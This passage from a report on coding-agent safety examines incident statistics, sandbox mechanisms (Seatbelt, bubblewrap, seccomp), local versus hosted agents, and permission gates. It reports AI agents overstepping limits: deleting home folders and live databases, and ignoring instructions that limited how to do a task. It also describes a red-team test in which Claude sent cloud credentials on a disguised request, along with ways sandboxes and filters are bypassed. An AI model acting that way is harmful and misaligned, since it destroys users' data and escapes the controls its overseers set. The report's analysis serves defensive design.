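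Bug fixing and setup work accounted for more than 65% of the incidents. The most common contributing factor, found in 244 incidents, was that the agent put its main task ahead of an instruction that limited how to do it. In 141 incidents, the agent treated something sensitive, such as a file of passwords, as if it were ordinary.

The study provides much weaker evidence on whether the model or the harness was at fault, because public reports rarely include a full log. The researchers examined 15 incidents in detail and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness. With so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because the researchers drew it from incidents with the three most common contributing factors. They had also excluded six agent frameworks whose issue pages mostly contained tool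 and usage problems, which may have removed many harness failures.

### Why reported incidents can't give failure rates

Of the 16,586 issues collected, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed safety failure. This percentage is not the chance that a coding agent will do harm. Calculating that would require the total number of runs, including those that went well and so were not reported.

The number of public reports depends on three quantities:

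reports = *N* × *p* × *r*

*N* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance that a run does damage, and *r* is the chance that a damaging run leads to a public report. Only *p* is a failure rate, and a count of reports alone isn't enough to calculate it.

Suppose that local and hosted agents each complete a million runs. Local agents do damage once in 100,000 runs, and half of the victims post about it, which gives ten incidents and five reports. Hosted agents do damage once in 20,000 runs, but only 4% of those cases become public, which gives 50 incidents and two reports. Local agents are five times safer in this example, but they look more dangerous if we count only reports. With different rates, counting reports could make hosted agents look more dangerous when they are actually safer.

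*r* probably differs between the two. A developer whose files vanish from a laptop notices quickly and can describe the loss online that day. A company may deal privately with a failure on its own servers, and the agency affected by the Medicare breach did not know about it for almost three months. But a failure at a hosted service with many customers may attract more press than one person's lost files. Nobody has measured the net effect.

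The GitHub study can't settle the comparison either. Its incidents came mostly from a few busy projects, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to the tools' popularity and active issue pages. They also warn that public repositories probably underrepresent failures inside companies. Claude Code usually runs on the user's own machine, so a collection with many Claude Code reports will contain many local incidents even if local agents are safe.

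Severe cases will also be overrepresented in the reports, because users are more likely to report a deleted project than a badly named variable. About 65% of the reported bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were of high or critical severity. The paper concludes that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", but its limitations section rules out estimating the chance of failure for any type of task.

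Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but the number of users may have risen too. Reports of agents losing track of a project fell from 22 in September to five in January 2026, but the January figure may cover only a week, because the researchers last accessed the issues they cite on January 7.

A fair comparison would measure the share of runs that did damage for local and hosted agents with similar tasks and access. Providers are the most likely to have the necessary records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, but those came from its own evaluations and training, not its customers' coding sessions.

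## How a command-line sandbox confines an agent

The home-folder deletions that OpenAI investigated in July 2026 were most common among users who had switched off Codex's sandbox. With the sandbox on, the model could still have issued the faulty command, but the operating system would normally have blocked it.

### One command, from proposal to refusal

Suppose a developer called Mia keeps all her files in /home/mia and starts an agent in one of her projects, /home/mia/shop. The agent writes a short script, cleanup.sh, to delete a temporary folder, but it gets the path wrong, so the script would delete all of /home/mia. The agent then asks to run "bash cleanup.sh".

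Permission rules evaluate a command by its text, and this text looks harmless. If the rules allow the command, the harness starts it inside a sandbox. According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex picks the sandbox that suits the operating system, starts the command as a new process inside it, and then examines the exit code and any error text.

The script starts rm, the standard program for deleting files. Like every ordinary program, rm can't change files on disk directly, so it requests each deletion from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks these requests, known as system calls, against the limits on the process. Mia's photos are outside the area where the process may write, so the kernel refuses to delete them. For each refusal, rm prints an error such as "Operation not permitted" or "Read-only file system" and moves on to the next file. The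 harness then passes the errors to the model as the result of its command.

The limits apply to rm even though the harness started only a shell, which then started rm. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* confirms that every process a command starts inherits the same boundaries. Coding agents need this because a single request to run a project's tests can start dozens of programs that the harness has no list of beforehand.

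The kernel checks what a process does, whatever the command is called, so the sandbox holds, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The "migrate diff" that wiped the personal website's database, for example, had a harmless-looking name.

### How network traffic gets out

The kernel can check a file's path, but it handles network connections by numerical address, not by website name. Claude Code therefore sends network traffic through a proxy, a program that runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox and makes connections for the commands inside. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no other link to the network. On macOS, the sandbox by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

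Suppose the agent runs npm, a tool that downloads JavaScript packages. npm reads the proxy's address from its settings and sends the proxy a request to connect to registry.npmjs.org. The proxy checks that name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so in an ordinary session Claude Code prompts the user to allow or deny the connection. If the user allows it, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it checks where a request is going but not what the request would do.

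Programs that ignore proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed address. "Migrate diff" would probably have failed for this reason. But the developer wanted the agent to work on the live database, and Anthropic advises running such tools outside the sandbox, which would have removed the protection.

In Codex, network access and the list of domains are separate settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a user turns on network access but not the proxy, sandboxed commands have unrestricted outgoing access.

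### The mechanisms

A harness must express its limits in a form the operating system can enforce. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) traces how Codex turns one short policy, such as "read only", into different restrictions on macOS, Linux and Windows.

- **Seatbelt** is part of macOS. The harness gives it a profile, which is a list of rules about what a process may do, and the kernel applies the rules to everything the process attempts.
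- **Bubblewrap** is a Linux tool that gives a process its own view of the disk. The harness can make the whole disk appear read-only, then add the project folder as a writable area. It can also cut the process off from the network.
- **Landlock** is a feature of the Linux kernel that lets a process give up access to parts of the disk, for itself and for any process it starts. Unlike bubblewrap, it leaves the process's view of the disk unchanged.
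- **Seccomp**, also in the Linux kernel, blocks chosen kinds of system call. It can refuse the call that opens a network connection, but it can't judge file paths, so harnesses combine it with another tool.

On Linux, Codex used to restrict file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks one type of connection to other programs on the same machine.

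Containers and virtual machines separate an agent further from the rest of the computer. A container has its own files and its own list of processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. gVisor, a tool from Google, reduces this risk by running a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

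Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user has selected and Claude's own .claude folder. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

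The extra separation matters most against a program that is trying to break out. A mistaken delete can destroy anything the process has permission to change, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. For mistakes like this, which real folders and credentials are inside the boundary matters more than the type of boundary.

### What the products do by default

The table compares the documented defaults of three command-line agents: Codex as of June 2026, Gemini CLI as of August and Claude Code as of October. The last three rows apply when the sandbox is on.

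| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | No, except in "yolo" mode |
| Readable | Almost the whole disk | Almost the whole disk | Most of the disk with the standard macOS profile; in a container, the project folder and the container's own files |
| Writable | Project and temporary folders, except certain settings files | Project and temporary folders, except .git and agent settings | Project folder and, on macOS, a few others |
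| Network | Only domains that the user has allowed | Off | Open with the standard macOS profile |

Codex checks whether the project is under version control and recommends read-only mode if it isn't, presumably because there would be no earlier version to restore. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which covers the company's own use of Codex, gives a configuration that forbids running without the sandbox.

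Even with its sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has configured it to stop instead. On Windows, the sandbox works only in WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. The developer who lost 48,218 files through Windows junctions in September probably couldn't have used the sandbox without moving the work to WSL2.

Gemini CLI also has a "yolo" flag, which approves every action automatically but, unlike the Codex flag, turns the sandbox on, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. The general setting for sandbox network access is off by default, but the standard macOS profile allows network access.

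According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving Google accounts on the individual, Pro and Ultra tiers on June 18, 2026, and those users can move to Google's Antigravity products. The settings in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* show that its sandbox is also off by default. Antigravity normally asks before running a command the user hasn't already approved, but users can let it run commands inside the sandbox without asking.

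### The same delete, three times

Mia's project folder contains uncommitted changes from this morning, several commits that exist only on her machine, and older commits that she has pushed to GitHub. The agent now runs cleanup.sh under three arrangements.

With full user rights, rm deletes Mia's photos, documents, keys and every project in her home folder, including the projects' git histories. System files and other users' files survive because Mia's account can't delete them. The commits on GitHub also survive. A backup drive survives only if its files aren't reachable through /home/mia.

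**With writes limited to the workspace**, the kernel blocks rm from deleting the photos, documents and other projects. But the workspace, /home/mia/shop, is also inside /home/mia, and the agent can write there, so rm deletes the project. A sandbox blocks individual operations rather than whole commands, so the same command can fail in one place and succeed in another.

How much of the project survives depends on the product. Codex makes the .git folder read-only, so all of Mia's commits survive and she loses only this morning's changes. This also prevents an agent from committing its work from inside the sandbox. Claude Code lets sandboxed commands make commits, so it protects only a few files in .git, and the same script could destroy the commits that Mia hasn't pushed. If Claude Code detects that a command would delete a critical folder, it applies its usual permission checks, but a deletion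 inside a script may not trigger them.

An agent that runs rm in a disposable container holding a copy of the project can delete everything under /home/mia in that container. Mia's own files are not there, so she discards the container and starts another. She loses only the agent's work that had not been saved elsewhere.

| | Full user rights | Writes limited to workspace | Disposable container with a copy |
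|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, documents, other projects | Lost | Survive | Survive |
| Mia's uncommitted changes | Lost | Lost | Survive |
| Commits only on Mia's machine | Lost | Survive in Codex, at risk in Claude Code | Survive |
| Commits on GitHub | Survive | Survive | Survive |

A container protects the project only if the agent works on a copy of it. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that Gemini CLI mounts the user's real project folder in the container, at the same path. The agent's edits then appear on the user's machine at once, and this deletion would too. Mia would lose the project, but her other files would survive because Gemini CLI doesn't mount them.

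The size of the workspace also affects how much damage a mistake can do. The configuration OpenAI describes for its own use makes the whole ~/development folder writable. Developers don't have to approve each project separately, but one mistaken delete could reach every project in the folder.

A narrower write permission would help. In Codex's permission profiles, "write" includes the right to delete files, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Anthropic's Cowork has a mode in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. That mode would have stopped cleanup.sh, though an agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it.

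### Why files and network both need limits

The agent deleted the PocketOS database with a request over the network, so limits on writing files would not have saved it. Blocking network access would not stop cleanup.sh, which would do the same damage offline.

The file and network limits also protect each other. Claude Code and Codex let sandboxed commands read most of the disk by default, which can include password files and private keys. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send those files out. Without file limits, it could gain network access by changing a program or settings file that later runs outside the sandbox.

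The same thing can happen by mistake. A git hook is a script that git runs automatically at set points, such as before a commit. If an agent wrote a faulty hook, the hook would run with Mia's full rights the next time she made a commit in her own terminal. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing git hooks, shell startup files and its own settings, even inside the project folder.

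Anthropic tested an agent with neither limit. In February 2026, one of its researchers persuaded a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in this situation, because the instruction came from the user and the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect.

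Hiding credentials from the agent would reduce both risks, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the user has to name them. PocketOS's token was in a file unrelated to the task, and such a file is easy to forget. A broader setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places where people keep their files, except the project. It would stop those commands from reading a forgotten token stored outside the project.

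### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The prompts fall because Claude Code can run most commands inside the boundary without asking. Docker's sandbox for Gemini CLI goes further and runs the agent without approval prompts by default.

The figure measures the drop in interruptions, which doesn't show how much damage the sandbox prevents. Claude Code could eliminate prompts without a sandbox by never asking for permission, and its users would be less safe. To measure the damage prevented, Anthropic would have to compare losses in similar work with and without a sandbox. The case for sandboxes rests instead on how they work. When the kernel blocks a command from deleting a file, the file survives regardless of why the model issued the command.

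### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox does little to stop a mistake from spreading through a project. The agent in the invoice example wrote only to the project folder, where it was supposed to write, and it could have done all its work in a sandbox if the company had allowed its database queries. The sandbox would have protected the rest of the developer's machine, but the invoices would still have gone to the wrong people once the job was running.

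Some tools work outside the sandbox, including Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that hides a password file from shell commands therefore doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it. Local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to services such as databases, run with the user's full access. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around all of these to run all of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure.

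Shell commands can run outside the sandbox too. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it have to exclude it, and it then runs with their full access. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In an ordinary session the user sees a prompt, but a rule that approves the command also approves the second attempt. Someone who allowed a command because the sandbox would contain it may not expect this. Users can switch off these retries.

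An agent can send harmful requests as well as useful ones to any service on the allowed list. A developer who lets an agent deploy code through Railway has to allow Railway's address, and a request to delete a volume may go to the same address. Anthropic now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function it can reach there. The proxy can't normally distinguish a deployment from a deletion, so the remedy is a credential that permits only the necessary actions.

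Sandboxes have sometimes failed, and Anthropic found that the parts it had built itself were weaker than long-tested ones such as seccomp and gVisor.

Even when a sandbox works as intended, the error from a blocked command can mislead the agent. If a database driver can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, the error may be "Could not resolve host", which normally means the address is wrong or the name service is down. An agent that takes the message literally might change a correct address in the project's settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake in the shared-folder task when it took a missing program for a lack of permission.

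Clearer messages help identify failures caused by the sandbox. When Claude Code's proxy blocks a connection, the harness includes the blocked address in the result. Gemini CLI can detect these failures and ask the user for the specific permission the command needs. But if a driver ignores the proxy and never connects to it, the proxy can't report a refusal.

A partial failure may be even harder to interpret. When cleanup.sh runs in the sandbox, it could print thousands of errors for the photos and documents of Mia's that rm could not delete. But rm prints nothing by default when it succeeds, so the output would not show that it had deleted the project. An agent that read only the errors could reasonably conclude that the sandbox had blocked the whole command and nothing was lost.

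## Whether local tools contain failures better than hosted agents

If cleanup.sh had run on a provider's server, Mia would have lost none of her own files. Even so, some developers think local command-line agents contain failures better than hosted ones, because a person can watch the work and step in. Supporters of local tools tend to picture a supervised agent in a tight sandbox, while supporters of hosted agents tend to picture one in a nearly empty container, and each of these setups is safer than the worst case of the other approach.

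### How a hosted job runs

Cursor's *Security overview* describes how the company's hosted agents, called cloud agents, usually work. Cursor starts a new virtual machine and copies the project into it, and the agent edits files and runs commands there. The agent then pushes its work to a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version unchanged, and opens a draft pull request, which asks a person to review the branch and merge it. Cursor saves the conversation and deletes the machine after it has been idle long enough. Claude Code on the web and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent work in much the same way.

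According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, the hosted machine usually copies Mia's current branch from GitHub, so the agent can't use or damage commits she hasn't pushed. If Claude Code can't get the project from GitHub, it uploads the repository from her laptop, including its history and any uncommitted changes to files git already tracks. It normally leaves out changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as .env.

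A hosted agent's fresh copy of the project includes its CLAUDE.md file, so a stale line in that file can mislead the agent just as it would a local one. Xu and Wu's corrective sentence tells agents to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation. If Mia had put that sentence in her personal instruction file, a hosted agent would never receive it, because that file stays on her laptop.

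A setup script then installs the software the project needs. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the company saves the disk after the script finishes and starts later sessions from that copy for about seven days. If the script installs the wrong version of a library, each new session starts with that version until someone corrects the script.

Network rules and credentials determine what the agent can affect outside its machine. The table gives the defaults from Anthropic's two pages, OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, GitHub's *Application card* and Cursor's *Secrets & Network*.

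| Hosted product | Network while the agent works | Credentials that its commands can use |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off | Environment variables, but not stored secrets |
| Claude Code on the web | Package registries, GitHub and major cloud platforms | Environment variables, plus GitHub access through a proxy that holds the real token |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub and common package registries | Access to one repository, plus secrets that the team adds to Copilot's own environment |
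| Cursor cloud agents | Open | Environment variables and runtime secrets |

Opening the pull request can start automated tests. On GitHub, these tests often use GitHub Actions, which runs scripted jobs, called workflows, on separate machines. A workflow may have passwords and deployment keys that the agent never had. If the tests pass and a reviewer merges the branch, another workflow may deploy the new code to customers.

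### Where a mistake can leave the container

Deleting the machine doesn't undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere. The most direct way for an agent to affect something outside the machine is to send a request to a live service. Claude Code's default list of allowed addresses includes all of Amazon Web Services' main domain, where many companies keep their data. The list would allow a request to delete files there, but the request would fail without a valid key. Cursor advises against allowing access even to all of Amazon's storage in one region, a much narrower permission, because an attacker could trick an agent into sending data there.

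Codex cloud has a setting that allows only the types of web request that normally read data and blocks those that create, change or delete it. This helps with mistakes as well as attacks. An agent could still download a package, but most accidental deletions through outside APIs would fail.

Hiding a credential from the model offers less protection. Cursor replaces runtime secrets with a placeholder in the agent's tool results and commits, which prevents leaks. But the secrets still exist as environment variables, so a mistaken command could use one to delete data.

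Add-ons can bypass the network rules. Claude Code's connectors, which link a session to outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so the session's list of allowed addresses doesn't apply to them. GitHub warns that Copilot's firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, which excludes MCP servers and setup steps.

Automated tests are another way for a mistake to do damage outside the container. Suppose the shop's tests empty the database before they start. This is harmless in the container, where the database holds only practice data. But the agent's edit might make the tests read their database address from the wrong setting. If the workflow fills that setting with the live database's address and password, the tests could erase the shop's orders, even though the agent never had access to them.

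By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval to get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

Claude Code's auto-fix feature watches a pull request, pushes fixes when a check fails, and may reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies could trigger tools that some teams use to deploy infrastructure in response to comments.

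An agent's false conclusions can also leave the container. When a user moves a cloud session to a laptop, Claude Code fetches the branch and loads the whole conversation. If the agent had wrongly concluded in the cloud that a database was a test copy, that conclusion would still be in the conversation on the laptop, which may be able to reach the real database.

Most mistakes that escape the container probably do so through an ordinary merge. Hosted products try to have a person review the code first. Copilot can push to only one branch and never directly to the main one. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the person who requested a pull request can't approve it, so on a team that requires approval, someone else has to review it. But a reviewer can miss a mistake like the invoice agent's, and the container gives no protection once the company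 has merged and deployed the code.

### The case for local tools

A person at a terminal can stop a mistake while it is still small. In *Why Coding Agents Keep Ending Up in the Terminal*, Chavez argues that terminals make an agent's work easy to inspect because commands, file paths and changes all appear as text. The agent also works in short steps: it runs a command, reads the output, makes a change and checks it.

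The timing of failures supports this argument. In the London study of terminal runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign of trouble came at step 16. A developer who knows the project and is following the run might object at step 7, while someone who reviews only the finished pull request has to find the mistake among all the work that depends on it.

Hosted agents often run without this supervision. Cursor's cloud agents run every terminal command automatically, while the agent in its editor needs approval for each one. Anthropic suggests starting several cloud tasks at once, which continue after the user closes the browser. Users can watch a hosted session and correct the agent, but they don't have to.

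The reviewer gets a set of code changes, which may not show what the agent did to produce them. If Copilot's firewall blocks a request, the pull request includes a warning with the address and the command. Each commit also links to the full session log. A harmful request that the firewall allowed would produce no warning, so the reviewer would have to find it in the log.

Local access can also be narrow. By default, Copilot's command-line agent can use only the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, and it asks before going further. Codex's local sandbox blocks network access, while Cursor's cloud agents can reach the whole internet. If both agents had a key to the same remote database service, a mistaken request to delete the database would fail from Codex's sandbox on the laptop but could succeed from Cursor's disposable cloud machine.

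Tools on the user's own machine are easier to check. Anthropic points out that developers can read the code of an installed tool and pin its version to prevent unexpected changes. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user approves it. This is a better argument for local tools than for local agents, because an agent on a laptop can call a remote service and a hosted agent can install a pinned package.

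The case for local tools is strongest when an attentive user gives one agent a narrow task, but people don't always work that way. In 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, a developer describes switching off Claude Code's permission prompts after approving too many of them without thinking. GitHub notes that people who run Copilot's command-line agent in autopilot mode typically give it full permissions.

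In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic cautions that this supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

### The case for disposable containers

In *The Laptop Is the Wrong Place to Run Coding Agents*, an April 2026 post in Photoroom's *Stories from the team*, Marek Zaremba-Pike argues that a local agent runs next to far more than the project, including the developer's cloud credentials, browser sessions, keys for logging in to other computers and connections to company systems. Developers at Photoroom, a photo-editing software company, had already merged hundreds of pull requests written by agents in a local workflow. Zaremba-Pike argues that permission prompts do little to reduce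 this exposure, because users gradually approve more commands and add more tools.

Watching the agents also became impractical as their number grew. Zaremba-Pike found running ten to fifteen agents in parallel on one machine very productive but "completely impossible to monitor safely". So local agents can be as unsupervised as hosted ones.

Photoroom plans to give its agents full permissions inside remote containers but very little access to anything outside them, with few credentials, connectors and reachable addresses. Zaremba-Pike concedes that running one local agent at a time and watching it closely reduces some of the risk, but objects that working this way gives up much of the productivity. The post describes a plan and has no accident counts from before and after the change. The protection would also come mainly from the limits on access, which the company has to set itself, so a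 remote container with broad credentials would have much the same problem as a laptop.

Haldar, in *The tension between local and cloud agents*, prefers local agents because of the same access that worries Zaremba-Pike. Haldar's agents can look through personal folders, open other projects with unpushed changes, use a browser already signed in to everything, and log in to other computers with stored keys. They can also use their earlier work, for example by checking a folder of past news briefings to avoid repeating a story. Haldar thinks cloud environments, which start clean, are right for companies but less useful for personal work.

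A mistake could damage anything on Haldar's list. The same access would let an agent delete unpushed work or send a message from a signed-in account. A tight sandbox would prevent much of this but also take away most of what Haldar values about working locally.

Users may not know how much is at risk. Alpert (2025) argues that when an agent has a whole laptop, it is too hard in practice to be confident that nothing within its reach is too sensitive. PocketOS's founder, for example, didn't know how much the forgotten Railway token could do. With a container, the agent starts with access to very little and the user adds what the job needs, so there is much less to check.

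Cursor maintains that hosted agents carry a different risk, "not a worse one", because an isolated machine with restricted network access and minimal permissions can be locked down more tightly than a typical laptop. That is true of a machine with those restrictions, but Cursor leaves the network open by default, so users have to restrict it themselves.

### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic compares the designs of three of its own systems: the container that runs code for its claude.ai chat service, the local sandbox in Claude Code, and the local virtual machine in Cowork.

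| | Disposable container (claude.ai) | Local sandbox (Claude Code) | Local virtual machine (Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Little delay | Starting a full virtual machine |
| What it asks of the user | Nothing | Understanding shell commands | Nothing |
| Blast radius | The container on Anthropic's servers | The local workspace | The folders the user shares with it |

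Two of these designs, Claude Code and the original version of Cowork, run on the user's machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user can approve one that runs without protection. Cowork's original design had no such program and allowed no exceptions. Anthropic concludes that the strength of the isolation should match the user's ability to supervise.

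The comparison is useful for choosing a design, but it doesn't measure how often each design prevents harm. It also has limited relevance to hosted coding agents, because the claude.ai container has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what Claude can do there. A Claude Code cloud session, by contrast, can change a real project and push a branch. The blast radius in the table also leaves out connectors, which let Claude affect outside services from both claude.ai and Cowork.

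### Reach, credentials, notice and reset

How well an arrangement contains a mistake depends on what the agent can reach, which credentials it has, how soon someone notices, and how easily the user can reset the system. The table compares the four arrangements from the start of the report on these factors.

| | Local, full rights | Local, sandboxed | Hosted, no live credentials | Hosted, live credentials |
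|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everything the user can reach | Mostly the project | A copy of the project and its branch | The copy, the branch and live systems |
| Credentials | All of the user's | Often readable, but of little use offline | Limited access to the code | Production keys |
| Time until someone notices | Short if a person is watching | Short if a person is watching | Often not until review | Often not until review, or when customers complain |
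| Reset | From backups | Restore the project | Delete the machine | Delete the machine, but restore live systems separately |

A hosted agent without live credentials does best on reach and credentials, and a local agent with full rights usually does badly on both. A sandboxed local agent and a hosted agent with live credentials are harder to rank. In Codex's default sandbox, an agent can't delete a remote database, but it can destroy this morning's work on Mia's real project. A hosted agent with a production key can't touch her laptop, but it could delete her customers' orders, which most shops would consider the worse loss.

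Hosted products also differ in how much code they expose. Copilot's cloud agent can access only the repository it is working in. A Claude Code session can access any repository that the user's GitHub account can access, including ones without Anthropic's GitHub app. Anthropic advises teams that want a narrower limit to set it on GitHub.

People may notice mistakes sooner when an agent runs locally, but this helps only when the mistakes develop slowly enough for someone to react. The PocketOS and Windows junction deletions each finished in under two minutes, which left little time to step in. A person has much longer to catch a wrong assumption that shapes the next twenty edits. Supervision is therefore better at stopping mistakes from compounding than at preventing sudden destruction, for which limits on access matter more.

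Hosted machines are the easiest to reset, but deleting one may not remove the mistake. Cursor keeps copies of a machine's disk for up to 90 days after their last use. GitHub restores the files and environment variables when a user resumes a stopped Copilot cloud sandbox. If the agent broke something before the provider saved the disk, restoring the disk also restores the damage. A user can reopen an expired Claude Code cloud session on a fresh machine, but the old conversation returns with any false conclusion it contains.

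Mia would have to start a new session from a good copy of the code to remove both kinds of damage. She could do the same on her laptop by running the agent in a disposable container that holds only a copy of the project. Resets are easy when the agent works on a disposable copy, which doesn't require a provider's servers.

### Why merged pull requests don't measure containment

The strongest measurements of compounding come from command-line agents. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents usually failed terminal tasks after a first mistake, so working in a terminal doesn't by itself keep a mistake from spreading. But these agents worked alone in disposable containers, so the results can't show whether a developer at the keyboard would have stopped them. Neither this study nor the London one compared local agents with hosted ones.

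An agent's acceptance rate is the share of its pull requests that developers merge, and anyone can calculate it from public repositories. It measures whether reviewers wanted the code, not whether the agent's mistakes stayed contained.

Suppose two agents each open 100 pull requests. Reviewers merge 90 from the first agent, but it deleted a customer database while working on one of them. They merge 60 from the second and reject 40 because the code is wrong, but that agent damages nothing outside its container. The second agent has the better containment record despite its lower acceptance rate. Each of its 40 rejections also counts as a success for containment, because a reviewer stopped a mistake before it reached the main version.

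Acceptance rates also leave out runs that never produced a pull request, including any in which the agent broke its environment and stopped. A merged pull request may also contain an undiscovered mistake, as the invoice job would have. Merged pull requests are therefore weak evidence that a workflow contains failures well. Photoroom's developers merged hundreds of them from a local workflow, but Zaremba-Pike still concluded that the laptop was the wrong place to run agents.

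### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test needs to run the same agent locally and in the cloud. Copilot's command-line agent is a good candidate because GitHub (2026) released previews of both a local and a cloud sandbox for it in June. Codex would also work, since OpenAI uses the same harness for it in the terminal and the cloud.

Researchers would give the agent the same tasks, model, files and time limit in all eight combinations of three conditions, which are where it runs, whether it has live credentials, and whether a developer is watching. All the "live" systems would be decoys, including a fake home folder, customer database and cloud account. Some tasks would contain traps based on real incidents, such as a settings file that labels the customer database as a test copy.

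The researchers would record how many later steps each mistake affected and, separately, how much it damaged the decoys. They would also time how long someone took to notice the damage and to repair it. A single score would hide the difference between a mistake that spoils twenty edits and one that deletes a database in one step.

Serious damage is rare, so the experiment would need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two damage rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent runs:

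*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In Rahman and colleagues' data, at most 2.6% of runs contained an unsafe action. Detecting a drop from 2.6% to 1.3% would require about 1,770 runs in each group, which would take a lot of developers' time if they had to watch half of them. Traps would make damage more common. If they raised the rates to 20% and 10%, about 200 runs per group would be enough, but the results would no longer show how often damage happens in ordinary work.

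If hosted and local agents did the same amount of damage with the same access and supervision, location would matter only through the defaults and habits that come with it. A second comparison, with every product on its default settings, would measure the effect of those defaults and could favor either side, depending on the products. For instance, Codex's local sandbox starts with the network off, while Claude Code starts on a laptop with no sandbox.

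## Permission prompts and automatic approval

When an agent runs on a laptop without a sandbox, the permission gate is the main control on its actions. Claude Code users used to approve or reject most commands themselves, but this changed in 2026, and a second model now usually does it.

### How a gate decides

Suppose Mia's agent tries to run the shop's tests with the command "npm test". Claude Code first compares the request with three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule permits the action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches. If Mia denies every command that starts with "aws", Amazon's cloud tool, a narrower rule that allows one of those commands has no effect. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. In manual mode, Mia usually gets a prompt.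 In auto mode, the request goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it.

Products check permission rules in different orders. Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules, so a team that copied its rules from Claude Code could lose some of its permission prompts.

Rules for shell commands match text, so the rule "git log *" covers any command that starts with "git log". When the agent chains several commands, each one has to qualify. But a command's text is only a rough guide to what it does. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that an agent usually writes and is not a security boundary. It directs users who need a firm limit to the sandbox.

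Developers can also add a script, called a hook, that the harness runs before an action. Mia could write one that blocks any command containing the live database's address. A hook can block an action the rules allow, but its approval normally doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

If the request reaches Mia, she can approve it once, approve it and save a rule for later sessions, or refuse. If she refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent.

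A gate checks one proposed action, while a sandbox limits what any action can reach. If a gate wrongly approves a script like cleanup.sh, the sandbox still limits the damage. But a gate can tell a request to deploy code from a request to delete a database when both go to the same permitted address, which a network filter usually can't do. Claude Code combines the two, which is how its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

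### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Those rates don't prove that users are careless, because an approval rate shows only how often people refuse prompts, not whether they refuse the right ones. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. Someone who refused 30 at random would look stricter, with a 97% approval rate, but would probably approve all 10 dangerous ones.

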